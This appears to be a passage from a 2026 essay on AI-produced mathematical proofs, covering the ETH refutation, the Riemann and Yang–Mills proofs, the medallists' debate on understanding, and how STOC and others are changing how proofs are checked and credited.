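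OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had found an algorithm that beats this bound for every choice of c, and Anthropic posted its own refutation. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler one available a month later.

The refutation also shows how much it can matter just to know whether a statement is true or false. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so the algorithm saves no time in practice. But researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments now rest on a false assumption.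 Szeider also checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found it correct, though it gives a weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Mathematicians will probably need much longer to digest the Riemann proof than OpenAI's refutation, which came with a paper that gave readers an explanation to start from. Any sufficiently fast algorithm also refutes the hypothesis OpenAI refuted, so researchers could look for an easier algorithm instead of simplifying the original.

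In May, on the day OpenAI announced its counterexample to Erdős's distance conjecture, mathematicians published what they called a "digested, human-verified version" of it. Kallel and El Louadi report that these mathematicians traced the counterexample's crucial ideas to earlier work. By contrast, a substantially simpler proof of the four-colour theorem took 20 years to appear, and it did not explain the result either.

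Length is the smaller obstacle to understanding the Riemann proof now that Anthropic has shortened the code. Number theorists already know the fields the proof appears to draw on, which should help them find its ideas, but they may not find a short explanation.

### Is solving problems the goal?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

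A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for new ideas, because nobody could solve one without them. In his essay on AI, Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a machine can solve the problem without giving people the ideas, the solution no longer shows that anyone has them. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, adds that if the goal were only to prove theorems, a computer could meet it by deducing one consequence of the axioms after another, with no attention to what they mean.

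András Juhász of Oxford takes the other side in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), though he does not name the declaration. He argues that mathematics should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. He imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but prefer to keep running their own experiments because they value the process. He thinks excluding AI from mathematical problems for the same reason would be just as hard to defend to the public.

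Juhász also finds the timing suspicious. Top journals and prizes long rewarded people for solving old problems, and some mathematicians began calling those problems proxies once AI could solve them. This is a fair criticism of how mathematicians have rewarded work, but the idea that the problems are proxies is much older. Collas (2026) quotes Thurston, who compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes and wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding."

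The cancer analogy is a good argument against banning AI from mathematics, but the medallists do not ask for a ban. It is weaker as an argument about understanding, because a patient can benefit from a cure nobody can explain, while much of a theorem's value is in what mathematicians learn from it. Juhász also has in mind "a checkable, human-readable proof rather than a yes-or-no answer". He wrote this four weeks before Alpöge released a proof that people could check but not read.

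Both sides therefore value understanding and disagree mainly about how AI will affect it. Juhász expects solved problems to lead to deeper questions, as they have in the past. The medallists fear that companies will announce solutions too quickly for anyone to write them up properly or find the new ideas in them. Neither side can speak for all mathematicians. Tao regretted that the medallists had no time to consult more widely, and Litt sees no consensus about the goals of mathematics.

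### Truth, knowledge and progress

The dispute runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same proof.

| Case | Is the theorem true? | Does anyone know that? | Has mathematics advanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof, 1879 | Yes, though the proof was wrong | No | Yes, others reused the method |
| Appel and Haken's proof, 1976 | Yes | Yes, with a computer's help | Partly, without an explanation of why the number is four |
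| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026 | Yes, the hypothesis is false | Yes | Yes, with simpler proofs soon afterwards |
| Alpöge and Claude's code, 2026 | Yes | Yes, if repeating a computer check is enough | Only a little so far |

Whether a theorem is true does not depend on anyone's understanding. If the Riemann hypothesis is true now, it was true in 1859.

Knowledge is the most disputed of the three. Friedman's standard in Proofs and Prompts is that he must study a result before he knows it, and most mathematicians would fail it for many of the theorems they use. Weatherall and Wolfson cite a more workable standard from Kenny Easwaran, who holds that a proof should let readers know the result without relying on the author's testimony. Sutherland and Rubinstein met this standard when they checked Alpöge's files. They relied on software, much as an experimenter relies on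 instruments, and people usually accept that experiments produce knowledge. Someone still had to understand the statement and how the check worked, but nobody had to understand the proof.

Mathematics advances when people can do something new with a result. They can use a bare fact, as Miller's test shows, but someone must understand the argument before it can lead to new methods and better questions. That person doesn't have to be the author. Kempe presumably understood his proof, which was wrong, and other people wrote the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

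The expectation Gibbons describes is therefore too strict a test of whether a theorem has been proved. It makes more sense as a rule about what authors owe their readers, which is what Conrad and Calegari were arguing about. An author who cannot explain a proof leaves the explaining to others, as Alpöge left much of it to Rubinstein and other readers.

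## What are mathematicians changing in how they check and credit proofs?

Conrad thought Alpöge should have understood his proof before releasing it, but no rule required him to. STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, now asks authors to show that they understand what they submit. Other mathematicians are rewriting AI-generated papers or judging whether a Lean theorem matches what its publisher claims, and some want employers and journals to reward this work. Most of these efforts are a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

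### STOC's new rules

The next STOC conference will be in Atlanta in June 2027. STOC tells authors that its program committee, the 99 researchers who choose the papers, considered many policies before voting for five. The committee expected a very large number of papers, many of them mediocre, and feared talks by people who could not answer basic questions about their own results. The call for papers contains specific requirements based on these policies.

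| Policy | What it requires | The committee's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Submission limit | At most five papers per author | The committee needs time to discuss each paper properly |
| Named authors | Human authors, who give their names | Authors should stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid |
| Public submissions | An identical copy sent to arXiv before the deadline | Authors will submit finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
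| Video | An explanation lasting 20–30 minutes | Authors should understand the result and be able to present it |
| AI use | Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantive use | AI can help with writing, checking and finding earlier work |

The committee calls these policies experiments, and authors can ask its chair for an exception.

Even with the limit of five papers per person, STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions. The committee had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. The limit affects only people who would have submitted more than five papers, so someone who used to write one good paper a year can still submit five weak ones. If three committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read. They can pass some to outside reviewers, but those reviewers work in the same field and face the same increase in papers.

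Showing referees the authors' names puts unknown mathematicians at a disadvantage. Referees already check beginners' work more closely, and a surge of AI-written papers gives them another reason to distrust a name they don't know. The American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals in 2022, while STOC is moving toward showing them.

STOC also expects authors to explain the main ideas within the first 10–12 pages, in terms that theorists outside the specialty can follow. The committee may reject a badly explained paper without a full review. The paper must also contain proofs that let readers verify its main claims. A Lean file therefore cannot replace a readable paper, and Alpöge's four-page note with millions of lines of code would almost certainly not have met these requirements.

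STOC requires a listed author to give the video talk and appear on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but not to deliver the presentation. The committee treats a paper as withdrawn if no video was uploaded by 16 November. A recording is a weaker test than a live talk because nobody can ask questions and an author could rehearse an AI-written script. But making a video for every paper takes some effort, which should discourage people from submitting results they have barely read.

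Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which would total roughly 700 hours, but they may reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering the paper's technical merits. Production quality does not count, but an excellent paper could be rejected because its author explains it badly. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it is still mainly judging the paper.

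Some mathematicians worry about who will lose out if communication counts for more. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an essay, *The right to think*, which describes research as a place that has welcomed some neurodivergent people, and perhaps the only such place for a few of them. Asking everyone for "the same style of public presence" may shut them out. STOC's rules reduce this risk because the videos stay private and a co-author can give the talk, but a sole author who presents poorly has to request and justify an exception.

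Authors will learn the committee's decisions on 1 February 2027. FOCS, another leading conference in the field, is also considering changes after a discussion at its business meeting on 9 November. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain priorities, such as selecting the best papers or introducing young researchers to the field. The survey is open until 4 January and is not binding.

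### AI-written papers and AI referees

Other organisers are moving towards disclosure. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text in papers for 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ban with a requirement to disclose substantive use of AI. This brings FAccT closer to the authorship policy of the ACM, the computing society behind both conferences. Human authors remain fully responsible for the paper and cannot list an AI system as a co-author.

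STOC has the same rule about human authors, so OpenAI could not submit its October manuscripts there under the company's name alone. A mathematician could put their own name on one, but would have to answer for it and explain it on video. Disclosure depends on the author's honesty. It gives a reader some idea of how the paper was produced, but not of how carefully anyone checked it.

Reviewers at STOC may use AI with the author's consent. They must describe in each review how they used it, and they remain responsible for their verdicts. The committee expects AI to help reviewers check correctness and search for earlier work, but wants them to evaluate the paper themselves.

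STOC's *Experimental Program* had already offered people submitting to the 2026 conference feedback from an AI tool based on Google's Gemini model, which its developers had optimised for mathematical rigour. Authors could use the feedback to correct mistakes before the deadline.

This is a sensible place to start, because authors know their own arguments and can usually dismiss a false alarm faster than a referee could. If the tool misses an error, the paper is no worse off, provided that its author doesn't assume a proof is correct because the tool found nothing wrong. Letting AI accept papers would be much riskier, since even after extra training, OSVerify missed more than a third of the wrong First Proof solutions when it ran on a weak model. STOC is exploring private AI tools for both authors and reviewers in 2027.

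### The Yang–Mills panel

OpenAI took one of its most important results, a proof about Yang–Mills theory, to a panel of outside experts. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's model produced that proof, along with Lean code. The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. A full solution must also prove that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles.

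David Gross, a physicist at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California, chairs the panel. Its other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe was well placed to judge whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem because he and Edward Witten wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem.

Lean could confirm that OpenAI's formal theorem followed from the axioms. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were also comparing OpenAI's definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean proof with the informal one.

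The formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that something exists can have this weakness if a different object also meets its conditions, as 3 + 3 did in Karazoupis's fake proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the panel had formulated stronger tests and the proof had passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that, like the weak theorem, a kernel cannot detect.

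The panel kept the proof private while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that by 5 November they were pressing the panel to publish it. The panel hoped to release the Lean version the following week and the 1,147 written pages later.

Douglas and colleagues accept that there are good arguments on both sides. They defend a short, fixed delay because it lets readers get a proof together with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. They point out that arXiv's moderators also hold papers for a few days. But they do not think a panel should set this policy for itself, and they want a professional society to organise a discussion. Until then, they will release material as it arrives. On 25 November they published everything they still held, marked each item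 as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about.

A delay also holds up outsiders, who could start explaining the Riemann proof only once they had the files. But they had less to judge in that case, because Mathlib already defined the Riemann hypothesis. For Yang–Mills, an early reader could easily have mistaken the weaker theorem for the one OpenAI had announced. Clearly labelling the files as unassessed gives readers much of the protection of a delay without keeping experts waiting.

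The panel's workload is growing. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a wider task that includes claims about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and about completing the Standard Model of particle physics. Others have also submitted work on Yang–Mills theory, and the panel cannot promise to review it all. Five eminent researchers can examine one famous result closely, but nobody could assemble such a panel for each of the 372 problems in the October release. According to the Xena Project, nobody had systematically run even its basic tests on the Lean code from that release by 12 November.

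An expert's approval can also go out of date. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a Lean project on a conjecture that links the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with functions from number theory. The project connected two existing repositories, one on the classification of finite simple groups. Its members had to judge whether the definitions meant what mathematicians expect and would still do so after future updates.

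Such reviews take a lot of work, so developers may accept a successful kernel check and keep producing code. Guu calls the result "semantic debt", in which people build on definitions that nobody has properly examined. The library still compiles, but its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on. Guu concludes that they must trust maintainers and experts, as mathematicians always have.

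### Rewriting and discussing AI-written proofs

The October manuscripts also need better writing and fuller citations. On 24 October, four researchers announced a shared online repository for improving them. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to take part, and asks for volunteers to review the revisions in particular subjects.

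The announcement does not mention pay or authorship for the people who do this work. Rewriting all the manuscripts would probably take at least as long as refereeing them. OpenAI has already published the results, so volunteers cannot claim the discoveries, and a department may not count a clearer version as research.

Calegari compares the task with the long effort by Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to rewrite the classification of finite simple groups. If that were all mathematicians had to do, he writes, it would be "a fairly thankless task". He recalls that many people lost interest in finite groups once they thought the classification was complete, even though rich questions remained, such as why the Monster exists. He wants mathematicians to treat AI-written results as a reason to investigate a subject further, and he wants departments to reward people who do so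 when they hire.

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has built a site for AI-generated proofs that may not have been checked. He describes it as a kind of GitHub, the site where programmers share and correct code. Users can point out gaps, propose repairs, identify results that are already known or certify that a proof appears correct. Trombetti (2026, *ProofForum*) hopes readers will gradually build confidence in a result, whoever generated it. A public record of failed attempts could also stop researchers from paying for the same AI search twice.

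Trombetti tested the idea with AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He has not checked every detail himself, which he considers part of the experiment. He thinks the community will learn something whether a reader finds an error, a known result or a useful argument.

He is right only if someone reads the papers, and posting them on another site does not give anyone more time to read them. The site does make checking more attractive, because it publicly records who found a gap or simplified an argument. But if many users post proofs they have not checked, as Trombetti did, ProofForum will add to the backlog it is meant to reduce.

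Trombetti supports formal proof but does not think it solves the whole problem. He says AI-written arguments also need "humanization", in which someone removes detours, supplies missing steps and finds the central idea. In his view, a mathematician who turns fifty pages into a clear five has made an intellectual contribution and deserves to be credited separately from the person who generated the proof.

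Another proposal is for small groups to share this work, and theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the three main arguments for it. First, a single author would look silly claiming to own a solution that an AI system found alone, while a group could treat the solution as common property and still get credit for the exposition. Second, the members would spread the ideas and be ready to look for generalisations. Third, they could work slowly, because announcing the group would warn others against accidentally publishing the same exposition first. That protection depends on good manners, which an AI company could ignore if it wanted to publish its own explanation.

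A similar approach has already worked for a famous problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles made of many small constraints. It says, roughly, that unless P equals NP, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. After OpenAI released a proof, Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied it closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

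Moshkovitz then gave two whiteboard talks on the proof at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and Aaronson helped arrange for her to repeat them in Austin on 4 November. The first hour was to review ideas that specialists already knew, and the second was to explain the new construction. The organisers also planned to broadcast the talks live and record them. Few of the October manuscripts will attract a group like this one, which included the person who posed the problem.

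### Credit for explaining

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) giving original "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs of open problems have received. A motivated explanation mainly answers the question "how would you think of that?", even if only specialists can follow it.

A proof usually starts with definitions, and every statement in it must be correct. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. It also covers why the theorem is worth stating and how people use it.

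For the square root of 2, such an explanation might begin with a search for a fraction a/b equal to it, which requires a² to equal 2b². Trying 7/5 gives 49 and 50, and 17/12 gives 289 and 288. After several near misses, a reader may wonder what prevents an exact match. Checking which of the numbers are even then leads to the proof.

Sanderson admits that nobody can judge an explanation as definitively as a proof, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He suggests asking, for each new idea, whether a reader can see where it came from. Referees could apply that test, though they would disagree about the answer more often than they do about correctness.

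Sanderson's best example of the present incentives is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. Timothy Gowers estimated that editing it took half his working time for about five years. He said he might not have done it without his Fields Medal, which had made him feel freer to choose unusual projects. A young mathematician looking for a permanent job could hardly take the same risk. Sanderson notes that people could see his proposal as self-serving, but his income does not depend on academic credit.

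In *A living scientific record* (2026), Massimiliano Gubinelli of Oxford proposes that the scholarly record keep each result connected to its reviews, comments, comparisons, later rereadings and "distillations", which rework the result until its central ideas are clear. Journals now publish, review, select and credit work in one event, while AI makes plausible papers and even plausible referee reports almost effortless to produce. Gubinelli says only original results receive full recognition today. Under his proposal, journals would continue as one of several ways to select and consolidate work.

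Under this plan, each review would state what the reviewer had examined. This would improve on published papers, whose readers cannot tell whether the referee checked every step or only the first half. The record would also preserve accounts of failed approaches, which outsiders may now hear about only in casual conversation. But mathematicians would have to write and maintain these additions, and many already lack time to referee. They are unlikely to do much more of this work unless employers give them credit for it.

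### When AI writes the explanation

Rewarding exposition may not help for long if AI can write it too. Rubinstein used three AI systems for his guide to the Riemann proof. Gubinelli discloses that Claude edited his essay, criticised drafts, checked references and drafted some sentences, which he then revised. Both men decided what to keep and put their names to the result. But once explanations count towards getting a job, other authors will have a reason to generate them in bulk.

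Referees would then have to judge fluent explanations without a proof assistant's kernel to check them. A misleading account of why a theorem is true can be hard to detect even if the theorem has a correct formal proof, because the proof may work for a different reason. Sanderson's format makes this harder because it includes deliberate wrong turns, which readers must distinguish from actual mistakes.

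A good explanation helps a student whether a person or an AI system wrote it. For an employer, however, the text would no longer be reliable evidence that its author understands the subject. It is harder for an author to fake understanding when questioned in person, but questioning takes more time than counting papers and suits people who think well aloud.
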